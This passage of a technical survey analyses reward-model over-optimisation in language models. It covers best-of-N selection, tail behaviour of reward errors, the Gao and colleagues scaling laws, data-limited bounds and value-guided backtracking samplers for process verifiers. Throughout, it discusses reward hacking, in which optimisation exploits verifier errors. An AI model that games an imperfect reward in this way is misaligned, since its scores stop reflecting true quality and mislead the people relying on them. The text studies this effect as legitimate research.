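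Best-of-N avoids the runaway score because, unlike a trained policy, it can make an output at most $N$ times as probable. To return a one-in-a-billion output one time in a hundred, it would need an $N$ of at least 10 million.

A heavy-tailed *score* does not by itself harm best-of-N either. Zhang and colleagues raised the scores of a small reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, and trained a language model on the transformed scores with a KL penalty. A stronger reward model, standing in for the true reward, rated the outputs higher at first and then much lower. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-N would have returned the same outputs as with the original scores.

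### The tails of actual reward models

Most measurements so far are of the distribution of scores, which is easy to observe, rather than the distribution of errors. The best-known ones are from 2024, when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the evidence for Starling was ambiguous.

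Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable under Llama that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. They concluded that these reward models were light-tailed. Earlier experiments had nonetheless found over-optimisation, and they suspected this was because errors depend on quality.

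Recent data support that suspicion. Yano and colleagues used six reward models from the top of a 2025 leaderboard to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator in mathematics, formal proof and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance, which is the pattern for reward hacking. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 was an exception. However, the variance mostly reflects ordinary outputs, so this evidence relies on the normal model to extrapolate to the extreme scores that decide best-of-N when N is large.

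The tail also depends on which outputs the reward model scores. Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models tend to look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a small language model to attack one of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward models with token sequences that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's rating of the outputs rose and then fell. An ordinary base model would rarely produce such sequences, so best-of-N is less exposed to them than training is.

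*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt from the candidates' scores. It rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, converts each rescaled score $\hat r$ into $1/(1-\hat r)$, and applies the Hill estimator, a standard method for power-law tails, to the largest values. The index measures how quickly scores become rarer near the maximum, but it cannot show whether the highest-scoring outputs are good, because it uses no information about true reward.

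Estimating a tail is difficult even with the right data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns of false positives in such estimates. The usual method fits a curve to the values above a high threshold and reports a shape parameter $\xi$, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for tails that fall off roughly exponentially or faster, and negative for bounded ones. A value of zero would not show whether drawing more samples makes the result worse, because normal, Laplace and log-normal errors all have $\xi = 0$ but, for bounded rewards, lead respectively to steady improvement, a plateau and a return to the base average.

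Small positive values of $\xi$ are also hard to detect. The standard error of the estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of errors above the threshold. Student's $t$ errors with ten degrees of freedom have $\xi = 0.1$, and $n$ must be nearly 500 for that to be two standard errors from zero. If the threshold is set at the top 5%, this requires scoring almost 10,000 outputs.

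## Do measured over-optimisation curves agree with the theory?

Researchers can draw many outputs and plot the true reward against $N$ instead of estimating the tail of the errors. This is expensive because people have to judge thousands of outputs per prompt. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

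### A large reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or *gold* reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score counts as the true reward. A smaller GPT-3 model wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxy's score is the estimated reward. They then selected responses by proxy score, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as selection became stronger.

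They measured strength by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with $\mathrm{KL} = \log N - (N-1)/N$ for best-of-N. The average gold score, relative to a single draw, followed

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at the base model's level at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the gold reward peaks at 19 candidates, for instance, the formula puts the return to the base level at about 8000.

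Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1000$, then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$. The new data agreed with the formula, which is much better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very weak optimisation, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

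Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and $b$, which governs the decline, fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted all sizes, and only $b$ changed. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2000 comparisons four times hardly helped, while training on 8000 different ones clearly did.

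The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether a 1.2-billion-parameter or a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the responses. The larger model gained less from selection because its score was higher to begin with.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to selection. The invisible-tail lemma shows that this isn't true in general, but it may be true of models that share a training recipe.

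If the gold score is normally distributed and the proxy's errors are normal and independent of it, selecting on the proxy never lowers the average gold score. The measured gold score does fall, so the proxy's errors must have heavier tails or depend on quality. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, attributing the shortfall in $a$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $b$ to extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

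### Is the best-of-N curve more than a fit?

The KL formula used for the horizontal axis is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when every output has a different score and the scores are continuously distributed.

Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $q$, repeated outputs make the formula overstate the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)q$. For $q$ equal to one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 at $N = 1000$ but 7.2 at $N = 60{,}000$, which is too loose to be useful. Short answers do repeat, so the published axis may overstate the divergence at large $N$. The fitted curve still describes how the gold score depends on $N$, because $N$ is the only variable in the formula.

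#### The rising part

Mroueh's main result explains the term $a\,d$. If the upper tail of the scores is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method of selection or training can raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For exactly normal scores, exponential tilting reaches this ceiling and best-of-N comes close to it:

| $N$ | KL divergence | Ceiling, in standard deviations | Average gain of best-of-N |
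|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 3.85 |

The last column is almost exactly 1.3 times $d$. If a fixed fraction of every point of score is real quality, as it is when true rewards and errors are normal and independent, the true reward also rises almost linearly with $d$. The measured proxy scores were close to a straight line but bent slightly downwards, and Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for them.

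#### The falling part

The term $-b\,d^2$ has weaker support. Mroueh derives a bound of a similar shape, in which the gain in true reward is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a constant times a KL divergence. The falling term follows directly from his assumption that the verifier overrates outputs by an amount proportional to that divergence. The bound also applies to tilting, and its two divergences are for different distributions, the realised one and the intended one. His bound for best-of-N assumes that no error exceeds a fixed size, and it never declines.

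The quantile identity shows what the fitted formula would require. Suppose that the average true reward $Q(u)$ contains a term $-b\log\frac{1}{1-u}$, so that quality drops by $b$ each time the score becomes $e$ times rarer. Averaging this term with the best-of-N weights gives a loss, relative to one draw, of

$$b\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1N\right),$$

which exceeds $b\,d^2$ by at most $0.58\,b$. The formula of Gao and colleagues therefore amounts, roughly, to a steady loss of quality per factor of rarity, on top of a normal-looking rise. No general theory predicts this. It can't continue forever if true rewards are bounded, because the formula goes to minus infinity.

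It also fails badly in the four-output example. A curve of this form drawn through the true rewards at $N = 4$ and $N = 17$ predicts 0.89 at $N = 256$, but the actual value is 0.08. In that example, all the damage comes from one kind of output at one level of rarity. An average over many prompts mixes defects of very different rarity, which may be why the measured curve is so smooth. The curves for single prompts were not smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score of the selected answer was $-0.52$ at $N = 1$, 0.48 at $N = 10$, $-0.34$ at $N = 100$ and 0.55 at $N = 30{,}000$.

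The general result on turning points is less specific than the formula but better supported. If $Q$ has a single peak, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak. Khalaf and colleagues show that plotting against the KL divergence instead of $N$ doesn't change such conclusions.

### How much selection can the training data support?

Gao and colleagues did not determine how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT studied this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026).

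Their theory starts from a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $\rho$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses and may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ away from a base model that knows nothing about the rewards. Whatever the method, the average gain in true reward is then at most

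$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}.$$

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the limit from $K$, it uses a standard inequality: for any function $f$ of the output, the average of $f$ after selection is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ before selection. Let $f$ be $t$ times the output's reward above the mean. For a normal reward the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so

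$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2\rho M$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The developer can therefore do no better than return the best of about $2\rho M$ normal draws, and their maximum averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2\rho M)}$.

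Under this bound, the data ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With $\rho = 0.01$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the bound. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses to rank them completely, then return the best of a random subset of about $e^K$ suitable responses. When both $K$ and the data are large, the gain is at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(\rho\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, this gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels give the same result in the limit.

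This theory explains the square-root rise and its eventual end, but it does not predict a decline. Its proxy is the best possible forecast of each reward from the data, and stronger selection with such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from real reward models falling short of that ideal. Real models also score responses that nobody has compared, and the theory represents all of this generalisation only by the single number $\rho$.

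#### The experiment

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 responses to each of 1000 prompts, which were split into 300 separate pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding whole prompts as $M$ grew. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8192 responses each, using both best-of-N and tilting, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached across selection strengths.

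They then fitted $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks for four choices of $f$. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit. Four of the ten settings were:

| Proxy and labels | Selection | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
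| 4B, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log M}$ lay between 0.947 and 0.992. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, $\log M$ fit as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

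When scaled to agree at $M = 600$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the two functions never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise over this range, so they are hard to tell apart. The fit also has a free intercept that the theoretical bound lacks. Because every prompt had 300 comparisons, the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The gold rewards were not quite normally distributed either. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution was skewed towards low scores. The trend holds despite this, which is mildly encouraging for the theory.

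#### What this implies for $N$

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(\rho M)$, because less selection leaves information in the data unused and more selection risks over-optimisation. Since $K$ is about $\log N - 1$ for best-of-N, the useful number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

This rule is far too loose to pick a particular $N$. With $\rho = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at around 16,000 candidates, while the guaranteed gain in their construction stops rising at around 21. Nobody knows $\rho$ for a real reward model, either. The rule is more useful for adjusting an $N$ that already works. After collecting four times as much data, a developer might try two to four times as many candidates, and should expect only a small improvement. Even this is an extrapolation, because the fits test the height of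 the peak and not the $N$ at which it occurs.

### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally produces the exponential tilt, so in theory it should be subject to the same errors as a sampler that tilts. With a pass/fail reward and a small $\beta$, the tilted distribution is almost the same as the one produced by threshold rejection sampling. For example, if the verifier accepts 11% of draws and $\beta = 0.1$, rejected outputs make up only 0.04% of the tilted distribution. Dorner and colleagues suggest that this similarity explains why training on filtered samples competes so well with reinforcement learning.

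The evidence they had in mind is from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In each round of their simplest method, RAFT, the current model writes four solutions to each mathematics problem, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and PPO, an older standard, also learn from the wrong solutions. RAFT++ is RAFT with two corrections borrowed from PPO, one for samples that came from a slightly older version of the model and one that stops any single update from counting too much. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was:

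| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Xiong and colleagues found that training only on accepted samples achieved most of GRPO's gain. This method learned faster at first, but the model's outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. They traced most of GRPO's advantage over plain reinforcement learning to its ignoring problems where every sampled solution is wrong. Their verifier compared final answers with known ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about fallible rewards.

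Training can move a model much further from the base model than selection at run time can. If a model learns to reproduce its own best-of-4 distribution exactly, best-of-4 from the new model is equivalent to best-of-16 from the old one, and ten such rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of over a million candidates. Training also changes parameters that all prompts share, so a habit that earns a high score on one prompt spreads to others. The model can then write responses that it would almost never have produced before. This is valuable if the high scores are deserved, but otherwise the model reaches the verifier's worst errors much sooner. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes over-optimisation in reinforcement fine-tuning to the high-reward tail, where the reward fails to separate excellent responses from merely great ones.

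Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N directly with reinforcement learning (PPO). At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning achieved less than best-of-N, and it began to over-optimise later. Tilting gives the highest average score possible for a given divergence, but PPO does not find the tilt exactly. It also changes the model in ways that don't affect the reward but still add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

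The KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting new labels along the way looks more promising on paper. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal steps of $d$, and the coefficients stay the same each time, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

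$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(a - b\log\frac dk\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The extra term is a pure gain, but it can't grow indefinitely with $k$ because the formula breaks down for very small steps. Gao and colleagues did not test for this gain.

### A model that can be solved exactly

In a simpler setting, we can compute the whole curve from the verifier's error. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a prediction problem in which the right answer to each question is a number given by a linear rule, called the *teacher*. A student learns this rule from noisy examples by Bayesian regression, so its predictions for a new question follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The system draws $N$ predictions. A judge uses its own linear rule to answer the question and scores each prediction by minus the squared distance between the prediction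 and the judge's answer. Soft best-of-N then picks one prediction based on these scores.

Write $y_T$ for the teacher's answer and $y_J$ for the judge's. Under weak selection, the expected squared error falls in proportion to

$$s^2 + 2\,(m - y_T)(m - y_J).$$

This is the covariance between the true reward and the score, up to a constant factor, as in the covariance identity for general weights. Some amount of selection therefore helps unless the judge's answer and the right answer are on opposite sides of the student's average, and far enough from it.

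As the number of candidates in ordinary best-of-N grows, the returned prediction approaches $y_J$, so the squared error approaches $(y_J - y_T)^2$. With $m = 0$, $s = 1$, $y_T = 0.5$ and $y_J = 2$, the judge's correction to the student's average is in the right direction but far too large. The expected squared error is 1.25 for a single draw, falls to about 0.66 with three candidates, and then rises towards 2.25.

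With a perfect judge the error instead shrinks like

$$\frac{\pi s^2}{N^2}\exp\!\left(\frac{(m-y_T)^2}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the usual 3.14. Doubling $N$ cuts the error to a quarter. That is a very different curve from the $\sqrt{\log N}$ growth in the normal theory, though the verifier is perfect in both cases. Here the student makes predictions close to the right answer fairly often, whereas in the normal theory better responses keep getting rarer without limit. A universal formula for best-of-N curves therefore seems unlikely.

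For a fixed number of candidates, selection should be softer when the judge is bad, so $\beta$ also has a best value. The best judge is not always the teacher, because soft selection moves the answer only part of the way from the student's average to the judge's target. A judge whose target lies slightly past the right answer makes up for this.

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same effects in language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct graded the answers using a simple prompt. Accuracy was highest at a finite number of candidates and a finite $\beta$. A more detailed grading prompt, which made the judge stronger, lowered the best $\beta$. With a reward model built to check each step of a mathematical argument, the error kept falling almost steadily as a power of $N$, but the exponent differed from the one in the formula. Halder and Pehlevan present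 these results only as qualitative support.

### When the "truth" is itself a model

In a gold-model study, the measured error is the proxy's score minus the gold score. What a user cares about is larger:

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_{\text{gold}}) + (r_{\text{gold}} - r^*),$$

where $r^*$ is now what people actually want. Gold-model curves show the effect of the first difference and leave out the second. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

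The riddle shows how the second difference arises. Best-of-10 returned the expected answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes letting water into their cavities, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the change counts as an improvement on the published curve.

The gold model's mistakes probably make the curves too optimistic. A proxy trained on gold labels also learns these mistakes, so selection by the proxy favors responses that both models overrate. In the 2022 study, all the reward models were also versions of GPT-3, which makes shared errors more likely. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, but their proxies still learned only from gold labels. At large $N$, the selected responses may also be as far from the gold model's training data as from the proxy's, so part of a measured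 rise or fall could be the gold model's own error.

Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT's question-answering data. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Collections of scored answers to questions with known solutions need no gold model, but they exist only for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

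## What happens when the score guides generation step by step?

The selection rules so far use scores only for finished outputs. If a proof goes wrong at step 3 of 100, the model still writes the other 97 steps before the verifier scores it. A *process verifier* scores partial outputs, so it can steer generation early. This adds a new source of error, because the system now relies on a score at every step.

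### The ideal score for a partial output

Let an output have $H$ steps, where a step may be a single token or a longer chunk such as a line of a proof, and write $y_{1:h}$ for its first $h$ steps. Suppose we want finished outputs in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,g(y)$, where the weight $g$ is 1 or 0 for an accept-or-reject rule and $\exp(r^*(y)/\beta)$ for tilting. The ideal score of a prefix is its *value*,

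$$V^*(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(y)\mid y_{1:h}\big],$$

the average final weight when the base model completes the prefix. With an accept-or-reject rule, this is the chance that the completed output will be acceptable.

Exact values solve the sampling problem. Choose each next step with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V^*(y_{1:h})}{V^*(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

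These probabilities sum to one because the value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations. When we multiply them over all $H$ steps, the value in each numerator cancels the next denominator. The product is therefore $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,g(y)$ divided by a constant, which is the intended distribution $p^*$.

Scoring each step can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the base model writes 32 letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and an output is acceptable if it contains no c. Only about one finished output in 431,000 qualifies. A step-by-step sampler rejects each c as soon as it appears, so it generates only 48 letters on average. In general, the computation needed to sample finished outputs grows with the largest density ratio $p^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of any whole output, while step-by-step sampling needs computation that grows with $H$ times the largest ratio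 for a single step. Dhruv Rohatgi, Abhishek Shetty and colleagues prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (October 2025) that no algorithm with only final scores can, in general, avoid the dependence on the whole-output ratio.

However, exact values are usually as hard to compute as the original problem, so developers train an estimate $\hat V$, typically by having the base model complete many prefixes and fitting $\hat V$ to the final rewards.

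### How errors multiply, and when they cancel

Let $\gamma = \hat V/V^*$ be the factor by which the verifier overrates a prefix. If the sampler uses $\hat V$ at every step and rescales the probabilities of the next steps to sum to one, the output distribution $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat p(y)}{p^*(y)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\gamma(y_{1:h})}{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\gamma(y_{1:h})\mid y_{1:h-1}\right]}.$$

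Each factor is the distortion formula for a single tilt, applied to one step. An output whose probability is inflated by 2% at each of 100 steps becomes $1.02^{100} \approx 7.2$ times as probable as intended. If the verifier also scores every alternative 2% too low, the total factor can approach $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

That is the worst case. If the verifier overrates all continuations of a prefix equally, the error cancels immediately. Independent errors also partly cancel. If each of 100 factors is randomly either 1.02 or 1/1.02, their product is typically between about 1/1.2 and 1.2.

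The errors cancel almost completely if $\hat V$ is *consistent*, meaning that the estimate for each prefix equals the average estimate for its continuations. Each step's denominator then equals the previous step's numerator, so the product reduces to $\gamma$ of the finished output divided by $\gamma$ of the empty prefix. With errors of at most 2%, no output becomes more than 1.04 times as probable, however long it is. Regression does not guarantee consistency. *Implicit* value functions, which derive the score from the ratio of two language models' probabilities, are consistent by construction, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why they seem to work better for guiding individual steps.

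Two of their examples show what happens without consistency. In the first, the verifier for the three-letter problem overrates every acceptable prefix ending in *a* by 2%. The sampler then writes *a* 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. For $H = 100$, a string of 100 *a*'s becomes 2.7 times as probable, but the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most 4 percentage points. For $H = 10{,}000$, the largest change is 38 points. The error distorts how often each output appears, but every output is still acceptable, so accuracy stays at 100%.

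In the second example, the verifier's error does lower the reward. The base model writes random bits, the true reward is the share of ones, and $\beta = 1/H$, so the intended distribution has 73% ones. The verifier gives each prefix the value it had before its last bit was added. This estimate is never off by more than a factor of two. But a 0 and a 1 get the same score, so the sampler picks each with equal probability, and the average reward is 0.5, the same as without a verifier.

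### A random walk that can go back

In the second example, the next score does reveal whether the last bit was a good one, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use this information. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler delete steps. Their algorithm, VGB (short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), walks on the tree of all prefixes. From $y_{1:h}$ it chooses between these moves:

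- add a step $y_{h+1}$, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1}\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$;
- delete the last step, with weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$.

The empty prefix allows no deletion, and a finished output allows nothing else. (In the version they analyse, the walk also stays put half the time, for technical reasons.)

If a prefix scores 0.6 but its continuations average 0.2, the walk goes back three times out of four. With the delayed verifier, except near the ends of the tree, the walk deletes the last token 65% of the time when that token is a 0 and 41% of the time when it is a 1.

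The connection between each prefix and its parent has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})$, and the walk follows each connection with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, it therefore visits every prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished output has only one connection, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,g(y)$ if the final score is exact. The walk then corrects the accumulated error because it visits finished outputs in exactly the intended proportions, and errors in the scores of partial outputs affect only how long this takes.

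The walk generalises one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum designed in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) places the generalised walk in a wider family of random processes that can rewind.

#### The guarantee and its cost

Suppose that $\hat V$ is within a factor $\kappa$ of $V^*$ for every prefix and exact for finished outputs. After on the order of $\kappa^4H^2$ moves, up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished output with probability at least $1/(8\kappa H)$. Conditional on the walk being at a finished output, the output's distribution can be made as close as desired to the intended one, and the number of moves needed grows only logarithmically with the precision.

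The factor $H^2$ arises even with exact values, because the walk is then equally likely to add to the prefix or delete from it. The prefix length changes at random, so it takes about $H^2$ moves to cover a distance of $H$. An output of 100 steps therefore takes about 10,000 moves instead of 100. The factor $\kappa^4$ accounts for branches that the verifier overrates, where the walk can spend extra moves. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished output raises the total to order $H^3$, but making the walk stay longer at finished outputs brings the total back to order $H^2$.

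If the final score is learned too, the walk converges to the distribution that this score defines. If the final scores are within a factor $\kappa_{\text{leaf}}$ of the true scores, each output's probability is within a factor $\kappa_{\text{leaf}}^2$ of its correct value, regardless of $H$. Backtracking prevents errors from building up over the steps, but errors in the final score remain, as they do when a system samples finished outputs.

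#### Average errors and best-of-N

A learned verifier is unlikely to be accurate for every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee, which requires only that $\hat V/V^*$ and $V^*/\hat V$ average at most $\kappa$ at each length, over prefixes of outputs drawn from the intended distribution. A longer walk, with on the order of $H^5$ moves, then achieves approximate coverage, which means it gives every output at least $\varepsilon/(48H\kappa^2)$ times its intended probability, except for outputs that make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the intended distribution.

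Best-of-N can turn this coverage into reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, and the intended distribution succeeds with probability $m$, a single run of the walk succeeds with probability at least $(m-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon/(48H\kappa^2)$. Taking the best of

$$N = \frac{48H\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac1\eta$$

runs therefore succeeds with probability at least $m - \varepsilon - \eta$. (The printed proposition divides by the coverage factor where its proof multiplies.) For $H = 100$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.1$, this is about 110,000 runs, so the result is more informative about growth: $N$ rises in proportion to $H$, where sampling finished outputs from the base model can require exponentially many. It also assumes that best-of-N uses the true reward. With a learned score, a large $N$ brings back over-optimisation.

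Keeping other kinds of average error small is not enough. Suppose exactly one 40-bit string is correct, and the verifier scores every prefix of up to 20 bits as zero. No score is off by more than one in a million, but a sampler gets no guidance until it has guessed the first 21 bits correctly, which has a chance of one in two million. A small mean squared error of the regularised value, $\beta\log\hat V$, is not enough either, although Huang and colleagues could bound the regret for finished outputs using the squared error of the reward. In the counterexample, half of the intended outputs begin with a step after which the scores contain no information about how to continue. The base model rarely takes this step, so its own outputs would hardly ever reveal the problem.

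### What trained process verifiers estimate

Many process verifiers are not designed to estimate $V^*$. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats process reward modelling as detecting the first error, so the score is the probability that a prefix already contains a logical mistake. Even a perfect detector can be a poor value estimate. A partial proof may contain no mistakes but follow an approach that the base model almost never completes, and a sampler guided by the detector will choose that approach too often.

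Training labels also introduce bias. Wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first decisive error, so correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in failed attempts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that verifiers trained on such labels tend to reward fluent, locally plausible steps too much, which it calls *overcredit bias*. These errors tend to shift scores in the same direction, so they are less likely to cancel out.

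Overcredit also breaks the assumption behind the main guarantee. If no completion of a prefix is correct, $V^*$ is zero, and any positive score is wrong by an infinite factor. With an exact final check, the walk still never returns a wrong answer, but it can waste many moves in that branch.

Backtracking may help even then. In one synthetic task in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the verifier had to learn a parity (whether a sum of bits is odd or even) at some positions, while the next position revealed the answer. Neural networks learn parities slowly, and the trained verifier learned the easy positions first, much like the delayed verifier. Once it had, VGB found correct outputs in less time than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length.

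### Experiments with backtracking

The most detailed comparison used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it an unusual opening of 16 brackets, trained a verifier on 10,000 of its completions, and drew 3,000 completions with each method. No method had access to the true reward.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
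| No verifier | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 16 tokens | 544 | 58.4% | 130 |

The method in the last row is close to ordinary best-of-N, since a completion has 17 tokens. It used more steps than VGB and got far fewer completions right. Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by a factor of five.

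Choosing the best of eight candidates for each token was slightly more accurate than VGB, but it produced only 18 different correct outputs. With 32 candidates, accuracy fell by five points and the number of different correct outputs fell to one. This resembles the over-optimisation of best-of-N, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single prompt.

In a second test, on 12 openings, the samplers did get the true reward for finished outputs. Error was defined as how far the positions of opening brackets differed from those in the base model's correct completions. VGB had a lower error than step-by-step sampling on all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. On 10 of them, it also took fewer steps than drawing whole completions until one was correct. The version with momentum was faster but lost VGB's advantage in distributional accuracy.

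These implementations stop at the first finished output the walk reaches. Stopping early saves time but can bias the distribution of outputs, and the theorems don't cover it. VGB's benefit also depended on the verifier's inputs. In writing test cases for Python functions, VGB was more accurate than step-by-step sampling when the verifier used the model's internal states averaged over all generated tokens, but not when it used only the state at the last token.

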